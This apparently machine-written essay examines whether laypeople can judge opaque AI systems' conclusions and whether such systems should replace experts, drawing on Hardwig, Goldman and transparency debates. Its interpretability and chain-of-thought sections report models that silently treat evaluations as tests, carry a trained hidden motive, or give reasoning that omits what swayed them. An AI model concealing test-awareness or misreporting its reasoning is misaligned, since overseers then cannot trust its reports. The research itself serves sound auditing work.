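# Whether non-experts can judge the conclusions of opaque AI systems, and whether such systems should replace human experts

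## Why people rely on experts they cannot check

People get most of their beliefs about medicine, law or engineering from others, usually from people whose reasoning they could not follow. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with what people learn from one another, studies when it is reasonable to hold such beliefs. AI systems now also give people answers whose reasoning they cannot follow. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) compares the authority that patients grant to clinicians with the authority that many people grant to generative AI tools, for tasks ranging from rewording emails to summarising patient consultations. People disagree about whether someone without the relevant knowledge can tell a good AI conclusion from a bad one, and about whether an AI system that gives better answers than the experts should take over their work.

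Suppose a patient's chest scan shows a small shadow on one lung. The specialist thinks it is an early tumour and wants to operate. The hospital's AI system, using the same scan, rates it as almost certainly a harmless scar. The specialist can describe the shadow's edges and density, and the system's output includes a probability and a paragraph of explanation. The patient has to decide by Friday, but she has no training in radiology, so neither set of reasons means much to her.

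### Believing what one cannot verify

According to an old ideal of rationality, which Kant expressed as the maxim to think for oneself, a patient should study lung disease until she can weigh the evidence. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people who follow this ideal on every question end up with worse beliefs.

Hardwig considered a case in which one person, A, has evidence for a claim, and another, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. He argued that B is rational in believing the claim, even if B has never looked into the matter, lacks the talent to do so, and could not understand A's evidence if A explained it. He thought it absurd to deny this. The members of a complex society together know far more than any one of them can learn, so if belief without first-hand evidence were irrational, people would become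 less rational as their society's knowledge grew. Someone who refused to rely on others would be left with crude and untested opinions on nearly everything.

Hardwig noticed that B's reason is odd because the patient's evidence is about the specialist, and only the specialist has evidence about the shadow. He concluded that B has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that A knows what A is talking about. One could fairly object that a competent doctor's opinion is evidence of a tumour, in the ordinary sense that it makes a tumour more likely. Hardwig thought the dispute was about what "evidence" means, and said that most of his argument needed only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

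The patient can check up on the specialist by asking her family doctor or another radiologist, but this only lengthens the chain of dependence, since she now relies on one doctor's word about another's. Hardwig thought the chain was sound only if it ended with someone who had the evidence. In a footnote on patients who face conflicting medical opinions, he called the problem of finding the best expert "often excruciating", but still insisted that such a patient should neither make his own diagnosis nor read up a little and then make one.

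Experts are in the same position outside their own area. The specialist who reads the patient's scan takes the physics of the scanner on trust. Hardwig's example was a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups divided up the analysis, which isolated 47 events of the kind they were after from 300,000 interesting ones. The group that handled about a third of the analysis spent some 60 person-years on it. Hardwig wrote that many co-authors on such an article will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge in such cases belongs to the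 group and not to any single member.

### Expert, non-expert, opaque

For the patient's purposes, an expert is someone or something that answers questions in a field correctly far more often than most people can. A non-expert lacks the knowledge to judge a claim in that field on its merits, and every expert is a non-expert in other fields. Not everyone accepts defining expertise by results. Hardwig tied it to sustained inquiry, because it is often impossible to say whose view is true. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), required many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions.

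Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, gives a counterexample to defining experts by their results. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question Max passes on. Max's answers are almost always right, yet it seems wrong to call him an expert, so Grundmann also requires superior evidence and the ability to reason from it. That is probably the better account of the ordinary word. But for a person deciding whether to act on an answer, Max is as good as Andrew as long as Andrew keeps answering his questions, and a definition by results has the advantage of leaving open whether a machine can qualify. Grundmann does not require experts to be able to explain themselves. He counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, although Ramanujan grasped the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs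 of them.

A source is opaque to a person who relies on it but cannot follow or inspect how it reached a conclusion. Ramanujan was opaque in this sense to colleagues who wanted a proof. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide. The time limit matters because the patient might be able to follow the specialist's reasoning after ten years of training, but she has to decide by Friday. Opacity also depends on the person, since reasoning that the patient cannot follow may be clear to a radiologist.

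### Two experts who disagree

Hardwig wrote that when experts conflict, the non-expert must either suspend belief or settle the matter on an admittedly non-rational basis. Goldman thought non-experts could do more. He asked whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other, and he called this the novice/2-expert problem. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. That principle doesn't help a patient when one radiologist says the shadow on her scan is a tumour and another says it is a scar, because she cannot believe both. She also cannot read the scan herself, as another radiologist could, to see who agrees with her.

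Goldman began by sorting the statements that experts make. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell whether they are true, either because she does not understand the words or because she understands them and has no means of checking. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to find out whether they are true. Suppose the AI system's explanation mentions that the patient had pneumonia two years ago, and that pneumonia can leave a scar of this shape. She knows whether she had pneumonia. Whether it leaves scars of this shape, and how far that should count against a tumour, she has no idea. An expert's argument usually contains some statements of both sorts, and the esoteric ones tend to carry the weight. (The line can shift with time, since a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later.)

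Direct evaluation means judging a conclusion by examining the evidence and reasoning for it. In Goldman's account, the hearer becomes justified in accepting the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. The patient mostly cannot do this, and fuller explanations may not help. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, gives the example of a physician who explains how she chose a cancer treatment, down to the doses and timings. If she gives enough detail to make a strong case, the patient is unlikely to have the expertise to recognize its strength. Grundmann adds that what laypeople find convincing is not a reliable guide to the truth, since people often find correct theories completely counterintuitive.

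Indirect evaluation means judging a conclusion by what one knows of its source. Goldman gives the example of a debate in which one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered. A listener who cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good can still infer that the expert who kept answering probably knows more, because that would best explain the performance, and then that this expert's conclusion is more likely to be true. Both steps can fail. Goldman warned that well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and Grundmann gives the method no substantial weight, arguing that a quack might do as well as a real expert or better. Goldman says a novice can also consider agreement among other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and past track records.

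Goldman presented this as a correction to Hardwig, whom he read as making trust in experts "blind". Their views are closer than that suggests, because Hardwig also required non-experts to have good reasons for trusting an expert. He accepted, too, that they may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. But he left vague where good reasons for trust come from and how much they help when two experts both seem qualified, and Goldman took up these questions.

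### Why the makers cannot read the network

If the patient doubts the specialist, another radiologist can go through the specialist's argument, but the people who built the AI system cannot do the same for its output, at least not in any detail. Neither philosopher considered this difference between her rival advisers.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that stand for words, or for the brightness of each point in a scan, and produces numbers that stand for an answer. The answer also depends on other numbers called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can have billions or even trillions of them. Nobody chooses their values, which come from training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that developers start with random values and have the model predict the next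 word of a text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. Networks that read scans commonly learn in a similar way, from images with known diagnoses instead of text.

Developers can print out every parameter of a trained network and record what every component does on a given input. But these records do not explain the network's behaviour, and they are of little use for predicting what it will do with a new input. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI writes that it designs the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that emerge. Each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to do many distinct jobs, so there is no single place to look for the reason behind an answer.

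Researchers have explained small parts of how AI models work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Even on short prompts, the tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, and it took a few hours of human effort for prompts of a few dozen words. OpenAI trained small networks with most of their connections set to zero. In one of them, it isolated the whole mechanism that decides whether a piece of text in a computer program should end with a single or a double quotation mark, but it notes that large parts of even these small networks remain uninterpreted. Newer models are still hard to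 understand, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to find out what its own AI is doing.

This challenges Hardwig's requirement that a chain of trust end with someone who holds the evidence. The patient relies on the hospital, and the hospital relies on the company that built the system. The company's engineers have no opinion about this particular shadow, but they may have evidence about the system, such as how often its earlier diagnoses matched the biopsies. So the chain ends in indirect evaluation, and nobody in it has evaluated the diagnosis directly.

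Whether that is good enough is disputed. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) describes the usual view among philosophers of science that scientists may rely on an instrument they do not understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Trust in this sense is appropriate only towards agents who could betray it and who can answer for what they do. Koskinen argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it in this way, and that when nobody fully understands how it reaches its results, the usual conditions for relying on an instrument are not met. Her argument is about scientific collaboration, and it does not show that the patient would be wrong to believe the system, which may still be right more often than a source that can be held to account.

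### Believing the AI and replacing the expert

If non-experts can recognise good AI conclusions, that is a reason to replace human experts, but it may not be enough to justify doing so. Replacement here means that people act on the AI's conclusion with no human expert reviewing it. For example, if a patient can tell that an AI system reads scans better than the human expert, the hospital has a reason to stop paying for the expert's readings.

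Suppose that out of 100 scans like the patient's, the AI system gets 5 wrong and the specialist gets 10 wrong. Suppose also that each scan shows either a tumour or a scar, and that the patient knows all this. If the two disagree and the patient has nothing else to go on, she should side with the AI. But whether the hospital can do without the specialist depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same scans, which their error rates don't show. If the specialist also misreads all 5 scans that the AI gets wrong, her readings never expose an AI mistake, and the hospital loses no accuracy by dropping her. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 15 scans, including all 5 that the AI gets wrong. A good enough further test on those 15 patients would catch every AI mistake, but the hospital needs the specialist's readings to know which patients to test.

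Accuracy is also only part of an expert's job. In *Trusting Experts?*, Ezio Di Nucci (2025) weighs whether people should trust a reliable but opaque AI. On one hand, if its advice is consistently right, people ought to trust it even without understanding it. On the other, in a setting such as policymaking, advice is easy to contest when nobody can find out the reasons for it, and may therefore be useless. He also raises the possibility that expertise depends partly on role. A system that helps to analyse biopsies might then not count as an expert, whatever its abilities, because it only supports someone else's decision. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) assumes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts but still defends human oversight, partly because experts who stop using their judgement may lose it.

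A large enough lead in accuracy could outweigh these considerations, but they have to be argued separately from the question of whom the patient should believe. Conversely, the patient may have no way of telling whether the system is any good, even though the hospital has excellent grounds for letting it read her scan without a human expert, because the hospital can test it on thousands of old scans whose outcomes are known.

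## Are AI systems more opaque than human experts?

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent, and a court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he couldn't find out how it had arrived at the rating. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner) compares this case with the ordinary work of judges, who assess defendants every day without explaining how they do it. Recruiters and doctors often don't explain their decisions either, and people seem to mind this much less than when an algorithm's decisions go unexplained.

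A company could satisfy Loomis by publishing its formula. The patient with the shadow on her lung is worse off, because even the engineers who built the hospital's AI system cannot tell from the network why it reached its conclusion. But nobody can read the specialist's reasons from her brain either, so the patient has only the specialist's word that the edges and density of the shadow made her suspect a tumour. If the hospital accepts that, it is not obvious why it should require more of the AI system.

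### The double standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that it should not. They suspected that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems that make decisions are no less transparent than people who make decisions.
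2. If that is so, people who worry that opaque AI ought to be more transparent are mistaken.
3. So they are mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues wanted AI systems to justify their outputs the way people justify their actions, and preferred this to explanations of the systems' internal machinery. A doctor, for example, explains a prescription by mentioning the patient's fever and cough, and isn't expected to describe the neurons involved in the decision. Such explanations make sense of behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

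Both sides can agree that a specialist is opaque to a patient. They disagree about whether the reasons an expert or a machine gives are the ones that produced the conclusion, and how much it matters if they are not.

### How well people know their own reasons

Much of the case that human judgment is opaque goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

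Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. They all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

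According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing how they made it. These explanations can be right if the actual influence was both noticeable and a plausible cause. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports.

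This weakens the parallel with experts. Shoppers who choose among identical stockings have no difference in quality to report. A radiologist looks at real differences and has spent years learning which of them matter. If she says that ragged edges made her suspect a tumour, she cites the kind of noticeable and plausible cause that people tend to report correctly. She might well not notice that the two tumours she saw that morning had also swayed her.

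More recent work suggests that people sometimes know their reasons rather well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average participant's correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.57 in a study of film choices. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices and were paid for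 accuracy, so they were probably doing more than inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* is less encouraging. What parents said mattered to them in a school correlated with the weights that their choices revealed at only 0.39 on average. In about 16% of cases, parents would have chosen differently if they had gone by their stated weights. (The figures are not strictly comparable. Morris and colleagues computed a correlation for each person, and the school study computed one for each attribute.)

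None of these people were experts doing their jobs, so the findings about stockings and rented homes are weak evidence of how often a radiologist's stated reasons match what she noticed in the image.

### Why human experts seem easier to understand

In three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, Bonezzi and colleagues tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human experts. Participants read about a judge estimating whether a defendant would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, a radiologist looking for disease in scans, or an algorithm doing one of these jobs. Half immediately rated how well they understood how the expert or algorithm decides, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice how little they know.

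| Decision-maker | Average rating given immediately | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the radiologist much better than the algorithm until they had to explain what a radiologist does. Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does it the same way. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and others that it is very difficult. Among those told it was easy, ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain the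 judge's method, compared with 0.48 among those told it was difficult. The same manipulation made no significant difference to ratings of the algorithm. Similarly, when participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, their illusion of understanding the radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36.

This supports the suspicion of Zerilli and colleagues that people overrate human transparency, but it does not show that humans and algorithms are equally opaque. The ratings measure how well laypeople think they understand, and laypeople may know almost nothing about radiology even if radiologists can explain themselves well to one another. People may also have grounds other than this illusion for trusting a judge who gives no reasons. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that judges reach their posts through long competition,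 which suggests that their methods are sound, and that a good track record could suggest the same about an algorithm.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. According to a prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a chain of thought can be unfaithful by including something that is not part of the model's actual reasoning or by leaving out something that mattered.

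The usual test of a model's written reasoning resembles Maier's swinging cord experiment. Researchers slip a hint into a question and, if the model's answer changes, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an effect similar to the one in the stockings experiment. Models often change their answer when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, then give logical-sounding reasons that don't mention the order. When given the correct answer as a hint, they often make up a derivation that leads to it.

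Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the researchers tried only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not reach the answer without it, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by inserting errors into it and checking whether the later text followed them. It concluded that the reasoning's influence on the answer depends on how difficult the task is.

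Models can also report how they make choices, somewhat as Morris's participants did. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly generated weights, which the models could not have guessed from common sense. The models could report these weights, and further training made their reports substantially more accurate.

People and models fail in similar ways, by giving plausible reasons that leave out what swayed them, and both can do much better in favourable conditions. It is hard to say which do worse, because nobody seems to have given radiologists and models the same test, and a percentage from 2025 may not hold for the models a hospital would buy now.

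### Looking inside a model

Researchers can change a single internal state of an AI model and see how its answer changes, which nobody can do to a radiologist at work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a component for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have had this effect if they had been wrong about what the original component represented.

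Such tracing takes hours of human work and requires a second, more readable network that imitates the first. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to describe a model's internal states without those hours of work. One copy of the model learns to turn an internal state into English, and another learns to rebuild the state from the English alone. The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the state accurately.

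Such descriptions can reveal information that the model's own text omits. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions indicated 16% of the time that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive. Auditors who had the descriptions but not the training data identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

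Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild a state and still be wrong about what the state does, just as a nickname can identify a person without being true of them. In some cases, Anthropic's researchers had separate evidence that a description was right. When one suggested that Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited it to "mouse", fed the difference back into the model, and got "mouse" about half the time. The claim that Claude believes it is being tested has less support. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it may only track whether a prompt looks artificial. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and says it reads them for general themes and tries to confirm what they suggest by other means.

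Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written reasoning differs from its computation. For each piece of text that a model writes, their method describes in words what happens in the model's successive layers. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to find where the reasoning is unfaithful.

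None of this would tell the patient why the system took her shadow for a scar, but nobody can do as much with the specialist's brain. A model may already be more transparent than a specialist to a researcher with enough time and full access to the network. The patient has neither the time nor the access, and the hospital may not have them either.

### Whether giving a reason binds the one who gives it

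Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions because people who give a reason also commit themselves to it. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience knows that colleagues would object to then hiring someone with even less. So even if the reason began as a rationalisation, the recruiter is likely to apply it from then on, which makes it a fair guide to later decisions.

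Peters finds support in experiments that others cite as evidence of human opacity. In these experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. But when they later chose between the same faces again, they picked the one they had defended. A study of political attitudes found a similar shift that lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

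Programs that explain AI decisions do not influence the systems they describe in this way. Peters's example is LIME, which varies the input to an opaque system, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the pattern. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. LIME might wrongly identify age as the basis for the predictions, and the error would persist until a programmer noticed it. A judge who wrongly cited age, however, would be under some pressure to start basing decisions on it.

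Peters adds that an expert's hunches often have a respectable origin. A doctor may have learned a rule explicitly, applied it until it became automatic, and then forgotten the reasons for it. Her snap judgement is opaque even to her, but it descends from something that other doctors have examined and accepted. (She may of course have absorbed her profession's prejudices in the same way, as Peters acknowledges.)

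The argument about commitment is strongest when someone makes many similar decisions in front of others. It is weaker for a patient who wants to know what made the specialist suspect a tumour in this scan. If the specialist's explanation was a rationalisation, following it consistently in later cases does not make it the reason she suspected a tumour in this one. The experiment with faces illustrates the problem, since people kept to reasons that had nothing to do with their first choice.

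Peters was also writing about explanation programs that are separate from the system they explain. A language model that writes out its reasoning uses that text as input when it generates its answer, so its stated reasons can affect its conclusion. But those reasons don't necessarily affect its answer about the next patient, and the model has no reputation among colleagues to protect. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI systems. That seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that AI is always at least as transparent as people.

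### Whether equal opacity would be good enough

Hill does not dispute that AI systems are as transparent as people, but he objects to the idea that this would settle anything. Two advisers may reveal equal amounts about themselves and still differ in the part that nobody sees. In people, Hill argues, that part evolved slowly, in similar environments, and is much the same in everyone, so others have a fair idea of what it can produce. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different goals.

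Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that carries out its instructions in a strange way that destroys humanity, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. He concedes that one can doubt this danger, but his example of racial bias does not depend on it. Zerilli and colleagues had answered worries about biased machines by saying that people are biased too. Hill replies that AI may discriminate, and hide its discrimination, in new ways that people's experience with human racism would not help them find. AI errors in medicine could be just as unfamiliar. Radiologists know that a tired colleague may miss a faint shadow, but none would think to check whether a network might be relying on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

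This is the best objection to the double standard argument, but it doesn't show that AI has to be more transparent. In Hill's own view, what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Examining the system's inner workings is one way to find out, and extensive testing may be another.

Malfunctions give a more specific reason to examine how an AI system works. When a technical detail causes a fault, an explanation in terms of reasons and goals will not locate it. An unfair result can also come from the design. Suppose a program directs extra care to the patients who need it most, and its designers measured need by past spending. It would rate a poor patient's need as low, which would seem a good reason not to direct extra care to that patient until someone checked how the designers had defined need. Human decisions also call for this sort of explanation, as when a neurological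 disorder makes someone shout, but less often. People also have a right to privacy, so a hospital would wrong its radiologists if it insisted on examining their brains. It can examine a network without wronging anyone, though the company that owns the network may object.

The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about. If a bank refuses a loan because an opaque system returned a low score, it may have no idea whether the score reflects anything that ought to count against the applicant. A loan officer who goes by a hunch may misdescribe it afterwards, but has at least thought about the application. One could answer that a bank gives applicants due consideration if it has carefully tested its system and found it fairer and more accurate than its loan officers. In any case, the duty seems weightier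 for loans and parole than for diagnosis, because a patient wants to know whether she has a tumour, while applicants for loans or parole are asking for something they might unfairly be refused.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, think that the demand for transparency is misdirected. If people want fair procedures and a chance to contest decisions, they need to understand why a decision is correct, and an account of how the algorithm reached it may not tell them. Zerilli and colleagues take a similar view of what sort of explanation to ask for. This view also makes faithfulness less important, because a good justification of a diagnosis remains good even if the system reached the diagnosis in another way. But a justification is not much help to a patient who cannot assess it.

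### Comparing AI with trained experts

Most of this debate compares AI with ordinary people who explain ordinary decisions. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, proposes comparing it with trained specialists, whom nobody expects to give explanations that most people can follow. Patients defer to doctors because medical boards certify them and can take away their licences. In Ross's view, people ask for transparency mainly as a stand-in for trustworthiness, which they could establish by other means.

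Ross derives three conditions for using opaque AI where the stakes are high from Hardwig's account of when a layperson may defer to an expert. The conditions are that neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended for the AI, that no transparent model could do it, and that nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available. Ross accepts that many existing uses of AI may fail the first condition. The hospital's system might be one of them, since radiologists have long read chest scans.

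That condition seems too strict. If the system gets half as many scans wrong as the specialist, the fact that people already do the job is a poor reason not to use the system. Ross's later guidelines are more lenient. The test is whether a transparent process, human or artificial, could do the job equally well, which includes being as accurate and fair. But the guidelines also treat human decision-making as a possible transparent option, which seems to conflict with Ross's own point that an expert's reasoning is opaque to almost everyone else.

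The larger difficulty, as Ross recognises, is that AI has nothing comparable to medical boards. People trust the bodies that certify doctors because their methods have worked for a long time, and nobody yet knows which methods of certifying opaque AI will work. Ross suggests that an AI system's history could be measured in epochs, or passes through its training data, so that a few years of human time would count as a long history. This is not convincing, because training can show how well a system has learned from its data, but testing a certifying body requires seeing how the systems it approved perform afterwards.

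### What is left of the charge

Zerilli and colleagues are right that some common complaints about AI also apply to human experts. The hospital should not dismiss the system's verdict merely because its explanation might be a rationalisation, or because nobody can trace every step that led to it. It would then have to dismiss the specialist's verdict too. Feeling that we understand the specialist is not a good reason to prefer her, since that feeling tends to fade when people try to explain what a radiologist does.

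Even if the specialist and the AI system give the same amount of explanation, the patient need not trust them equally. When she listens to the specialist, she also relies on knowing that medical schools train radiologists in much the same way, that other doctors are familiar with their usual mistakes, and that a bad radiologist can lose her licence. She may know nothing comparable about a new AI system, which justifies asking for more evidence about it, though that evidence need not come from looking inside the system. Extra scrutiny becomes less necessary as people learn what kinds of mistakes a particular system makes, but this learning may have to start over when the developer replaces that system with a new one.

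## Agreement, credentials and interests as signs of expertise

Some of the five signs that Goldman offered novices are more useful to the patient than others. She can't follow the arguments about her scan and may not know how often either adviser has been right before, but she can ask for another opinion, look up the specialist's qualifications and consider who profits from an operation. People have long judged one another in these ways, but it is less clear how well these signs work when the adviser is an AI system.

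### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that a tumour and a scar are equally likely before anyone looks at the scan, and that every source the patient might consult is right 80% of the time. A source is then four times as likely to report a tumour if there is one (80%) as if there is only a scar (20%). One report of a tumour therefore raises the odds of a tumour from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second source agrees, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds multiply by four again. A third independent source that agrees raises them to 64:1, a probability of 98.5%.

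If the second and third sources repeat the first, they will say "tumour" whenever it does, even when it is wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Most real sources are partly independent. Suppose a second radiologist adopts the specialist's opinion half the time and otherwise reads the scan herself. She agrees with the specialist 90% of the time when the specialist is right and 60% of the time when the specialist is wrong, so her agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

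| Who says "tumour" | Odds of a tumour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source and another that copies it half the time | 6 to 1 | 85.7% |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| Three independent sources | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three copies of one source | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Goldman illustrated the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman also showed that even a follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second radiologist can avoid being one by reading the scan without knowing what the specialist thought. She can also listen to the specialist's reasons, look hard for objections, and agree only if the objections fail.

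A small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who follow one another. Goldman thought that a novice who knew roughly how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs should not side with the creationists, even if the creationists outnumbered the scientists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices may presume that experts are independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field commonly get some of their opinions from the same third party.

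### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

The patient could paste her scan report into three chatbots and see whether they agree. Asking one chatbot three times would be like consulting three copies of one source. Chatbots from different companies may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Errors were also more strongly correlated among more accurate models, which are the ones non-experts would naturally want to consult.

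*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern more recently. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The majority may have done worse partly because weak models counted equally with strong ones. But if 15 independent sources were each right only 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right about 95% of the time, so shared mistakes probably matter a good deal. Human lawyers might fall for the same tempting options, so these figures don't show that models are more alike than lawyers are.

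There is less evidence on hard science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions and found six that all four got wrong. The models also tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. However, at least one comparison was based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

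On a question with two possible answers, such as whether a shadow is a tumour or a scar, two systems that are both wrong always agree. The value of their agreement therefore depends on how often they are wrong about the same scans. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. A hospital could calculate this for two scan-reading systems by running them on old scans, but a patient could not.

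A non-expert might do better to check whether an AI system agrees with a radiologist, since the two learn in such different ways. But a network trained on scans labelled by radiologists may have picked up their mistakes. The radiologist's agreement is also weaker evidence if she sees the system's conclusion before forming her own, unless she then checks it critically.

### Licences for doctors and machines

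A medical licence spares patients from having to collect many opinions about their doctor. Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass trainees who accept the claims and have mastered the methods that the certifiers consider fundamental. A credential is therefore weak evidence of expertise if the certifiers' own field is unsound. Goldman cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was in serious doubt despite their emphasis on credentials.

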